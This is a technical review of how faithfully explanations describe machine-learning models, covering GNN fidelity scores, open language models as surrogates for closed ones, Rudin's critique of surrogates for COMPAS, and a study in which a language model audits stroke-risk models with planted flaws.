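If an explanation has two edges and α₁ = 0.1, a draw deletes neither edge 81% of the time, one edge 18% of the time and both 1% of the time. If losing one nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers f by 0.5 and losing both lowers it by 0.7, the randomised Fid+ is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.7, or about 0.10. Most draws delete no edge and leave f unchanged, so an average over 50 draws has a standard error of about 0.03. The gap between 0.092 and 0.056 in the MUTAG example is only slightly larger, so it is weak evidence by itself. For explanations this small, an analyst could avoid sampling noise by computing the exact expected value from all four possible outcomes.

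Zheng and colleagues also define an explanation as good if, once we know that a graph contains it, the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the GNN's output. Calculating this ideal measure directly requires knowing how all possible graphs are distributed, so they call a practical measure *well-behaved* if it ranks explanations in the same order.

Their main theorem states that the randomised score (Fid+ minus Fid−) is well-behaved in an idealised setting where each class has its own characteristic subgraph and the GNN becomes less reliable as inputs become less typical. The GNN's chance of agreeing with the best possible classifier is (1/(d + 1))^δ, where d is the number of edges separating the input from the nearest typical graph. With δ = 0.1, that chance is 93% at one edge and 79% at ten. The result also requires very large graphs, a δ close to zero and a low minimum error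 rate.

The theorem gives only limited support to the method as people use it. It compares explainers that return the correct subgraph with probability p and otherwise return nothing, so it doesn't cover plausible but wrong subgraphs. It also sets α₁ to k/(2n²), where n is the number of nodes and k is smaller than the number of edges in the correct subgraph. For 2-nitronaphthalene, with 13 nodes and a two-edge explanation, α₁ would be about 0.3%, far below the default of 10%. The printed proof also has a gap, because it shows only that a lower bound on the score rises with p, not that the score itself rises.

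### Tests against known explanations

The experiments are more persuasive. Zheng and colleagues used four datasets with a known subgraph behind each label. Three were synthetic, made by attaching small patterns such as cycles or grids to larger graphs, and the fourth was MUTAG. They started from the known subgraph and made it steadily worse by removing a share of its edges and adding a share of the edges outside it. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of wrong edges. This correlation should be −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−. GCN and GIN are two common types of GNN.

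| GNN | Dataset | Fid+ | Randomised Fid+ | Fid− | Randomised Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN | BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
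| GIN | BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

In seven of the eight rows, the randomised measures ranked the explanations in almost exactly the right order, while the standard ones often failed to. Perfect correlations are fairly easy to reach here, because each covers only six quality levels, after averaging over many graphs. Random damage is also an easy test, because real explainers are more likely to return a connected piece of the wrong part of the graph.

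For GIN on Tree-Grid, all the measures rank the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task, but they report a test accuracy of 97% for GIN and 94% for GCN, whose explanations the randomised measures ranked perfectly. GIN may instead rely on something other than the grid, since a GNN can predict the label without using the subgraph that determines it. If so, that subgraph is not the correct explanation of GIN's predictions, and the measures may have been right to rank it low.

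The results depend heavily on the probabilities. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for the randomised Fid+ had the wrong sign when α₁ was above 0.2. An analyst without known explanations can't tune α₁ this way, but can check how unusual the altered graphs are. Zheng and colleagues checked this for BA-2motifs by using a small neural network to compress each graph to two numbers, then comparing the distributions. The altered graphs stayed close to the originals at α₁ = 0.1 and differed more as α₁ increased.

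Choosing the largest α₁ that keeps the graphs realistic seems sensible, but it has two problems. A graph can be close to a real one and still be impossible, like a molecule with a single detached oxygen atom. Mild deletion also tests a weaker claim. With α₂ = 0.9, the GNN receives nearly the whole molecule, so a low Fid− no longer shows that the explanation is enough by itself.

### Retraining the network to cope with deletions

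F-Fidelity, a 2024 method from several of the same researchers, changes the network instead of the test. It fine-tunes the target on inputs with random parts missing, then deletes only a limited random share of the explanation. The network has therefore been trained on inputs like the altered ones, but the scores describe the fine-tuned network. They apply to the original only if fine-tuning didn't change what the network relies on.

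In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) use retraining to produce explanations rather than to score them. They point out that methods like GNNExplainer give fractional edge weights to a GNN that was trained only on edges that are present or absent. In one of their examples, a GNN classified a graph correctly until they changed the weights to 0.9 for the relevant edges and 0.3 for the rest.

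Their method, STORE, begins with explanations of the original GNN. It gives the edges in those explanations high random weights and the other edges low ones, trains a surrogate GNN on both the reweighted and the original graphs, and explains the surrogate. It can repeat this cycle, but three rounds are usually enough. Chen and colleagues measured explanation quality by AUC, the chance that an edge in the known explanation gets a higher weight than an edge outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. STORE raised the average AUC in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset. For PGExplainer, which trains one network to explain many graphs, the AUC on MUTAG rose from 0.533 to 0.774. Many of the other gains were smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs.

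A higher AUC may not mean a more faithful explanation of the original GNN. STORE trains its surrogate on the true labels, using graphs that emphasise the edges in the first explanation, so the surrogate learns to rely on those edges. Chen and colleagues found that the original GNN on MUTAG could stay accurate when the relevant edges had low weights and the others had high weights, which suggests that it used the rest of the molecule. The surrogate was accurate over a wider range of weights, including when almost only the relevant edges remained. Its explanations may therefore match the chemistry better while describing the original GNN less accurately.

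They do prove that the two networks share the same explanation under certain conditions. Each graph must have a single correct explanation, which stays the same when the graph gains more edges. Both networks must also be close to the lowest possible error rate, and that rate must be close to zero. The GCN that Zheng and colleagues trained on MUTAG classified only 81% of test molecules correctly, so at least one of these conditions fails for a network like that.

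### GNNExplainer on random graphs

Chen and colleagues trained a new GNN and a new explainer for each of the ten runs. Across these runs, ordinary PGExplainer had an average AUC of 0.672 on BA-2motifs with a standard deviation of 0.326, so its quality varied widely from run to run.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, studied this kind of variation for GNNExplainer. They trained GNNs to distinguish two types of random graph with 300 nodes. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, edges join random pairs of nodes. A Barabási–Albert graph grows one node at a time, and new nodes prefer to connect to those that already have many edges, which creates a few large hubs. Each node came with four features:

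- its degree, or number of edges
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected to each other
- its core number, the largest k for which it belongs to a group whose members all have at least k neighbours within the group.

All the GNNs were 100% accurate. The two types of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed, so the researchers expected degree to be the most important feature. But for GCNs, GNNExplainer usually gave higher scores to neighbour degree and core number than to degree. The scores also changed with the type of GNN, number of layers, size of the internal vectors and random seed. Only the clustering coefficient, which is low in both types of graph, scored consistently low.

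Similar variation appeared in a harder task based on four real networks, including US airports and protein interactions. The GNNs had to distinguish three sets of randomised copies, each preserving more of the original degree structure than the last. Accuracy was again perfect. On the airport graphs, the clustering coefficient had almost no importance for GIN but clearly mattered for the other two types of GNN in the copies that preserved the most structure.

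Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer is an unreliable guide to how GNNs make predictions. The explanations did vary between seeds, but GNNExplainer may not be the cause. Each new seed gave the GNN new starting weights, so GNNExplainer was explaining a different model each time. If several features can separate the classes perfectly, different GNNs may use different ones, just as retrained models of the breast cancer data differed in their use of perimeter and area. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one fixed GNN would separate the variation due to GNNExplainer from the variation due to retraining.

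The mismatch with theory is also less damaging than it seems, because the scores that contradicted the theory could be correct. These GNNs average over all the nodes, and both types of graph have about the same average degree, so degree is useful only if the GNN first transforms it nonlinearly. Neighbour degree is easier to use, because its average is higher when there are hubs. Core number is easier still, because if each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph adds three edges, practically every node has a core number of 3, whereas Erdős–Rényi graphs of the same density contain a mixture. Swapping one feature's values between graphs of the two types and running the same GNN again would settle whether the scores are correct, which perfect accuracy can't do.

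### Criteria that disagree

Even with realistic inputs and a fixed target, two tests of faithfulness can prefer different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight criteria for explanations that score the features of an input or select some of them. They sort the criteria by what each requires:

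| What the explanation should do | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Predict how the output changes when features change | Explanation infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Identify features whose disturbance changes the output | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| Identify features that support the output, so that the rest matter little | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, prediction gap on unimportant features |

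Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same formulas as Fid+ and Fid−, with words in place of edges.

To show that criteria can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Replacing one feature at a time with a baseline value lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations that each score every feature. Infidelity uses all four scores, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-scoring features.

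| Feature scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion, and all the scores are calculated correctly. Removing feature 3 or 4 alone hardly changes the output, but removing both lowers it by 19. Comprehensiveness can detect this joint effect, but infidelity can't because here it changes only one feature at a time.

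Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because "this explanation is faithful" is an incomplete claim. A list of important features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. To complete the claim, an evaluator must decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They recommend basing these decisions on what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves.

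Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with an approved profile and divides the difference in score among the applicant's characteristics. One method in the official guidance compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score, and applicants also need to know where they fell short. Both are reasons to choose a profile close to the approval threshold. The procedure allows this, but its published example uses a considerably stronger profile.

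Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat characteristics that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. Ranking characteristics by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one of them changes nothing.

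The same reasoning can help choose a test for a molecule. A chemist looking for a safer compound needs to know what happens when something else replaces the nitro group. Replacing it with hydrogen gives naphthalene, a real molecule with all its bonds intact, so a change in the prediction is much less likely to come from a strange input. A developer who suspects that the GNN relies on the carbon rings would instead keep the nitro group and compare real molecules with different rings.

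## Using an open language model to explain a closed one

Many of the most widely used language models are closed. Outsiders can send them text and read the reply, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, but they can't inspect the weights. Researchers need the weights to find circuits or build attribution graphs, so those outside the companies study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that the findings also apply to the closed one. The open model serves as a surrogate, although nobody fitted it to the closed model's outputs and it may be just as hard to interpret.

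In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a stand-in works. They compared eleven models: four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran five of these themselves, with full access to the internals, and reached the other six through interfaces that return only probabilities. Three of those six were large Llama models, which are open, but the researchers lacked the computing capacity to run them and so treated them as closed.

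### Log-odds and deleted sentences

The main dataset was BoolQ, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". For each of 3,270 questions, the researchers calculated the log-odds of the answer,

ℓ = ln P(true) − ln P(false),

which is positive when the model favours "true". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recalculated. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.09, so the log-odds are 2.30. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the log-odds fall to 0.69, and the sentence's effect is 1.61. A negative effect means that the sentence favours "false".

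For every pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated r², the squared correlation, between the two models' log-odds and between their sentence effects. Unlike a percentage of matching answers, r² also reflects how strongly each model favours its answer. It doesn't change if one model's log-odds are all three times as large as the other's. The medians were as follows:

| Quantity compared | All 55 pairs | The 30 open–closed pairs |
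|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Effects of deleting a word | 0.168 | 0.130 |

All 55 pairs agreed less on sentence effects than on log-odds. Agreement on sentence effects ranged from 0.031 to 0.826 across pairs and was highest between two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The r² of 0.451 should be compared with the value expected if the effects did not depend on what the sentences said, and with the highest value possible. To estimate the first, the researchers shuffled one model's effects among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. After shuffling, r² was still 0.175, mostly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017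 after, so the two models' answers depend to some extent on the same evidence.

Random variation between runs limits how high r² between two models can be. Over five repeat runs, GPT-4o's effects correlated at 0.953 and GPT-4.1's at 0.958, so r² between the two could be at most about 0.953 × 0.958, or 0.913, the lowest limit for any pair. Correcting each pair for its own limit raises the median r² only from 0.451 to 0.455, so random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

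Variation between runs doesn't explain the low figure for words either. Among the five models that the researchers ran themselves, which give identical results every time, the median fell from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. Deleting one word often leaves a broken sentence, unlike the text models are trained on, and models may differ in how they respond to such input.

The results for closed models leave out some deletions. The interfaces return only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model is almost certain of "true", "false" may not appear and the log-odds can't be calculated. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically removed about a quarter of the deletions, the ones on which a closed model was most confident. The study also excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because they provide no token probabilities.

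In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the evidence, testing ten alternative system prompts on 400 examples from ANLI, a dataset about whether one text follows from another. They compared GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models from the same company. The average r² between the models' log-odds under the new prompts was 0.84, but it was only 0.095 for how much each prompt changed those log-odds. Some of this difference may be noise, because a small change is harder to measure than the log-odds themselves, and the upper limit above applies only to deleted sentences.

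### Why attention agrees but predicts little

For the five models with accessible internals, Chlenski and colleagues also measured attention from the final position, where the answer begins, to each sentence. Averaged over all heads and layers, this attention was very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers had little in common with those of the others, attended to the same sentences. But one model's attention was almost useless for predicting another model's sentence effects, with a median r² of 0.002.

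This is partly because attention is never negative, whereas an effect can be positive or negative depending on which answer it favours. Suppose three sentences receive attention of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05, and their effects are +2, −2 and 0. The correlation between attention and effect is zero, even though the model attends most to the two sentences that have an effect. If we ignore the signs of the effects, the correlation is 1.

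When the researchers ignored the signs in the real data, r² rose to 0.20. Some of that came from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect. For sentences in the passage, r² was 0.14, or 0.11 after adjusting for sentence length. So attention only weakly indicates how much a sentence matters.

A more basic reason is that attention shows where a model reads from, not what it does with the information. Before answering, the model has a final internal state, which is a long list of numbers. One direction in that space separates "true" from "false", and the effect of deleting a sentence is

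effect = (size of the change in the state) × (length of the true–false direction) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the change and that direction. If the change has size 10 and the direction has length 1, a cosine of 0.1 gives an effect of +1 and a cosine of −0.1 gives −1. Most of the measured cosines were close to zero, so a slight difference in angle could reverse the effect.

The models agreed well on the size of the change (a median r² of 0.843) but poorly on the cosine (0.201). The first figure is inflated because deleting part of the instructions changes every model's state a great deal. For passage sentences alone, agreement on size was 0.599. Some of the agreement in attention may also arise because every model receives the same instructions, passage and question in the same order.

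These results are a reason not to treat similar attention as evidence that two models work the same way. The study didn't compare circuits or attribution graphs, so it doesn't show whether either would carry over from one model to another.

### How much is agreement on the right answer

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models agree on answers more than on reasons, but Chlenski and colleagues note that most of these models usually answer correctly. Their log-odds therefore tend to be positive when the correct answer is "true" and negative when it is "false", which alone produces a high r².

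For example, suppose two models' log-odds average +3 on "true" questions and −3 on "false" ones, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Even if the models vary independently within each group, so that r² is zero there, r² across all the questions is 0.64. Pooling the two groups raises r² much less for sentence effects, because an effect is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the overall lean towards one answer cancels out.

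The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within each correct answer, and then only for questions that both models answered correctly:

| Questions included | Log-odds | Sentence effects | Pairs agreeing more on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models right, "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
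| Both models right, "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap nearly closes among questions with the same correct answer. It reverses when both models are right, partly because keeping only correct answers removes all the log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range of values tends to lower a correlation.

The table weakens the claim that models agree more on answers than on reasons, since the two figures measure different things. It doesn't change the finding that agreement on sentence effects is only moderate. The table also casts doubt on a claim in an earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity*, on the ICML website, that findings carry over to a closed model only if the two models agree on predictions. Two models can differ considerably in confidence and still rely on many of the same sentences.

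Agreement on predictions is still useful for choosing a surrogate. When the researchers ranked the 55 pairs by each kind of agreement over all questions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

### When the open model finds the right sentence

An auditor can't use an average over thousands of questions to decide whether to trust the explanation of one answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore measured how often Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, identified the sentence in the passage that most affected GPT-4o's answer.

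They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence, which they could calculate without GPT-4o. Qwen found GPT-4o's most influential sentence on 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, guessing would succeed on 29% of the questions, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would succeed on 63%. Word-matching could therefore also handle much of what Qwen got right there.

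The results were similar for the other five models reached through an interface, with matches on 76% to 86% of the top third and 43% to 53% of the rest. Those six models agreed with one another about as often, typically on 78% of the top third and 49% of the rest. By this measure, Qwen predicted a closed model's answers about as well as another closed model would.

Qwen's confidence could not replace this ranking. On the third of questions where Qwen's log-odds were most extreme, it typically matched the closed models' top sentence 57% of the time, compared with 61% on the rest. A model can be very confident because several sentences support the answer, or because the passage never mentions what the question asks about.

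The second possibility also explains why the method works poorly for "false" answers. A passage usually states a true fact in one sentence, but when the answer depends on something missing, there may be no sentence to delete. When Qwen answered "false", it matched the closed models on only 53% to 68% of the top third.

The surrogate was least helpful when the closed model made a mistake that Qwen didn't share. In those cases, it ranked the influential sentence in its top third only 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 66% to 80% when both models gave the same wrong answer. This is a serious limitation for investigating errors, because an open model that gets the question right does little to explain why the closed one got it wrong.

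### Two features that always coincide

Two models can agree on every answer while relying on different features if those features always occur together. Suppose a target model marks an email as urgent if it mentions a deadline, and a surrogate marks it as urgent if the sender has attached a red flag. If every email in a collection of 1,000 has either both features or neither, the models will agree on all of them.

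| Deadline | Flag | Emails | Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | urgent | urgent |
| no | no | 700 | not urgent | not urgent |
| yes | no | 0 | urgent | not urgent |
| no | yes | 0 | not urgent | urgent |

The two models agree on all 1,000 emails, so predictive fidelity is 100% and kappa is 1. Neither held-out emails nor a bootstrap would reveal a difference. Yet an explanation based on the surrogate would give the wrong reason for all 300 urgent emails.

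An analyst can reveal the difference between the surrogate and the target by changing one feature alone. If the analyst removes the flag from an urgent email but leaves the deadline, the surrogate's output changes and the target's doesn't. The test is informative because the data didn't contain emails of this kind. The difference matters in practice as soon as senders stop using flags.

The features don't have to coincide perfectly. If 20 of the 1,000 emails had a flag or a deadline but not both, the models would still agree 98% of the time. Nearly duplicate features, such as the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus, are common in tables of data, and a passage of text often contains several cues to the same answer.

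### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS score

This problem is central to Rudin's (2018) case against surrogate explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. In that model, race still had an influence after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

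Rudin objects that a surrogate can predict a score well while using different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model may use race to make up for a relationship it can't represent. An invented example shows how this can happen. The target's score depends only on a person's age, and falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

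| Group | Age | Target's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The surrogate starts at 4 for a 30-year-old, subtracts 0.4 for each year above 30 (or adds 0.4 for each year below) and subtracts 2 for anyone in group B. It reproduces every score in the data exactly, although the target does not use group membership. For a 30-year-old in group A, the target would give 2, but the surrogate would give 4. The data contain no such person, so they do not reveal the error.

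Rudin says that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) goes further and attributes the whole controversy to a flawed explanation of a black box. That is hard to establish while the formula is secret. It also wouldn't settle whether the score is fair, because a score that never uses race can still affect racial groups differently through other features.

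Rudin also argues that users can't trust a surrogate that agrees with the target 90% of the time, because its explanation is wrong in the other 10%. This is less of a problem when an analyst can query the target and compare outputs to find the disagreements. Cases where the outputs match but the surrogate's reasons differ from the target's are much harder to notice. People can also deliberately build misleading surrogates.

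Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and replacing black boxes with readable models wherever the stakes are high. Such a replacement seems realistic for predicting arrests. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But no short list of rules could replace a language model, which has to answer questions about almost any text.

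### Useful without describing the mechanism

Defenders of surrogates reply that a model doesn't have to be literally true to be useful. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no space, yet it predicts the pressure of air well under ordinary conditions. Similarly, *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) argues that, "when things go well", a surrogate can help people understand a black box by serving as an idealised representation of it.

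Whether a simplification does harm depends on what the user wants to know. The gas law's simplification has little effect on a calculation of pressure but makes the law useless for estimating the size of a molecule. Similarly, a linear model of COMPAS might predict next month's scores accurately, but its coefficient for race could be a product of the simplification. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that science often uses deliberate distortions and proposes a way to judge whether those in an explanation are acceptable. Leading methods that score features or suggest counterfactuals have problems by this standard, so the use of distortions in science doesn't automatically justify their use in these methods.

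In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that an open model can be a useful stand-in when the goal is practical. One LIME explanation can take 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers could cost more than $100. They instead generated explanations with small open models, and reported that these had over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made from GPT-4o and cost up to 88% less.

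The 90% and Chlenski and colleagues' 0.404 for open–closed pairs measure very different things. Liu and colleagues' method uses the small model's explanation only when both models give the same answer, and otherwise queries GPT-4o. Fidelity here is how often an explanation correctly predicts GPT-4o's label for altered copies of an input, and the 90% is relative to the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations. If those predicted 80% of the labels, the small model's would need to predict only 72% to reach 90%. Always predicting the original label would do as well if 72% of the altered copies kept it.

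Their practical tests are more convincing because they measure the effect on GPT-4o itself. In one, the researchers used explanations to choose which worked examples to delete from a prompt, and kept deleting as long as GPT-4o retained at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 55% of the examples using the small models' explanations, 60% using GPT-4o's own and 46% at random. The small models' explanations therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own gave.

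In another test, the researchers added misleading examples to the prompt and removed those that the explanations marked as harmful. On a task about everyday physical reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.7% with the small models' explanations, 91.5% with its own and 79.6% when examples were removed at random. Someone cleaning up a prompt can accept such an explanation without knowing how GPT-4o uses the examples, because they can easily check the effect on accuracy. But a defendant who wants to know whether race affected a risk score needs an explanation that correctly describes what the score depends on.

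## Clinical risk models with planted flaws

Outsiders can't check an explanation of COMPAS against its formula because the formula is secret. Researchers can instead deliberately give a target model a known property, such as a reversed risk factor, and test whether an explanation shows it. This lets them mark the explanation right or wrong, which they can't do by measuring agreement on outputs or by resampling.

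An experiment with simulated patients shows why resampling is no substitute. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. In one simulation, the risk rose once a laboratory value, l₃, passed 6, and l₃ did not interact with any other laboratory value. Yet three networks trained on bootstrap samples of one cohort all contained a negative interaction between l₃ and l₁₀ (−0.55, −0.57 and −0.85 on the log-odds scale). An analyst who had only the networks would probably think such a consistent effect was real, but Liu and Yang knew it was an artefact of training because they had written the simulation.

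However, the networks did contain the interaction. An explanation that reported it would have described the networks correctly, even though the interaction was wrong for the patients. A fair test of an explanation therefore needs ground truth about the model itself.

### Stroke models with one flaw each

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, then planted flaws in models trained on real patient data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. The models predict either death within six months or "death or dependency" at six months from 25 details recorded at the start, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up one curve per input and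 a few interactions. All eight models were about equally accurate on patients who joined the trial later.

They then made three flawed copies of each model by adding a term to its output, the log-odds of the bad outcome:

- A subgroup with too low a risk. One copy subtracts 1 from the log-odds of women who have lost half their field of vision, which would turn a risk of 50% into 27%.
- A reversed risk factor. If drowsiness raises the log-odds by 0.8, the copy subtracts 1.6 for drowsy patients, so drowsiness now lowers them by 0.8.
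- An implausible step. The log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

This gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. Since the flaw is part of the output, each flawed copy certainly contains it.

### Queries, blinding and scoring

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 risk models three times. It could write code that sent invented patients to the risk model and returned their log-odds, but it had no access to the risk model's internals or to patient records. The prompt described the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention that flaws had been planted.

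In each run, Astra had to list the model's problems and write a surrogate for it. The surrogate was a sum of linear terms, products of two inputs, and *hinges*. An example of a hinge is 0.03 × (age − 70) for patients over 70 and zero for everyone else.

For comparison, an analyst fitted a standard surrogate to each model's log-odds by least squares. The surrogate had a smooth curve for each of the three continuous inputs, a coefficient for each of the other 22, and two interactions chosen in advance. This method also needs only the model's outputs, but the analyst used real patients' inputs, whereas Astra had to invent its own.

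Random identifiers hid which models were flawed, and Liu and Yang finalized the key and the scoring rules before the first run. A review at that stage found that when Astra's code failed, the error message could show the layer that added the flaw. They closed this leak and later found no attempt to look inside a model in the logs of these runs.

A program did the scoring and counted a subgroup as found if the reported and true groups of patients had a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 and the reported shift was −0.5 or lower. This is fairly lenient, because if the flaw affected only women with lost vision, a report that named everyone with lost vision could pass as long as at least half of them were women. Astra had to name the right factor for a reversal, and the right input, direction and approximate position for a step.

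### Fidelity and detection

Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 on the later patients, compared with 0.959 for the analyst's, and were better for 28 of the 32 models. Both sets did worst on the neural networks.

| Target model | Astra's surrogate (R²) | Analyst's surrogate (R²) | Flaws Astra found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 6 of 6 |
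| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 6 of 6 |

Part of Astra's advantage comes from its surrogates including more interactions between inputs. A subgroup flaw is such an interaction, and the analyst's surrogate had only two, while Astra's had a median of about 25. Astra's surrogates were also three times as long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. The study didn't try a shorter surrogate from Astra or a longer one from the analyst, so it doesn't show which method is better at equal length.

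Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so in effect it found 23 of 24 flaws (95% interval: 80% to 99%). Because the runs also agreed on the one model where Astra missed the flaw, comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

The flaw Astra missed was a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder, a problem with perceiving space, in a logistic regression. Both surrogates fitted the logistic regressions best and the neural networks worst, yet Astra found every flaw in the neural networks. Higher fidelity therefore didn't go with better detection, although a single miss is far too little to measure a relationship. The analyst's surrogate adds no evidence about this relationship, because Liu and Yang used it only to compare fidelity.

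A surrogate can have high predictive fidelity and still miss the flaw that an auditor most needs to know about. Suppose that a surrogate matches a flawed model exactly, except that it omits a flaw that shifts the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup containing 6% of patients. Its mean squared error is 0.06. If the variance of the model's log-odds is 2, the surrogate's R² is 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97, which is higher than the analyst's average.

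Liu and Yang wrote a script to search for the flaws, and it found all 24, also using only queries. They knew which kinds of flaw to search for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. An auditor may therefore not need a language model to find familiar kinds of flaw. A language model could be more useful for kinds that nobody has thought of, but this study can't show that because its prompt listed all three kinds in the study.

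### Wrongly alleged problems

Astra also reported a great many other problems. Its 96 runs produced 1,132 reports, mostly of steps. A program checked 1,089 of them against the models and passed those with an average effect of at least 0.25 in the reported direction. Only 434 passed. After seeing this, Liu and Yang sorted the failures:

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| In the model, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
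| True only for some patients | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but exaggerated its importance, though 15% of all the reports checked had no apparent basis in the model. None of the script's 45 reports failed, but this is weak evidence of its precision because the script chose what to report using the same measures as the check.

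In 68 of the 69 successful runs, Astra put the planted flaw at the top of its list. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so a top item doesn't show that the model is seriously flawed. Checking that item helps, since it passed the check in only 6 of the 24 runs on clean models. Even so, if one model in ten had a serious flaw, an auditor who checked the top item for 100 models would flag about 9 flawed models and 23 clean ones.

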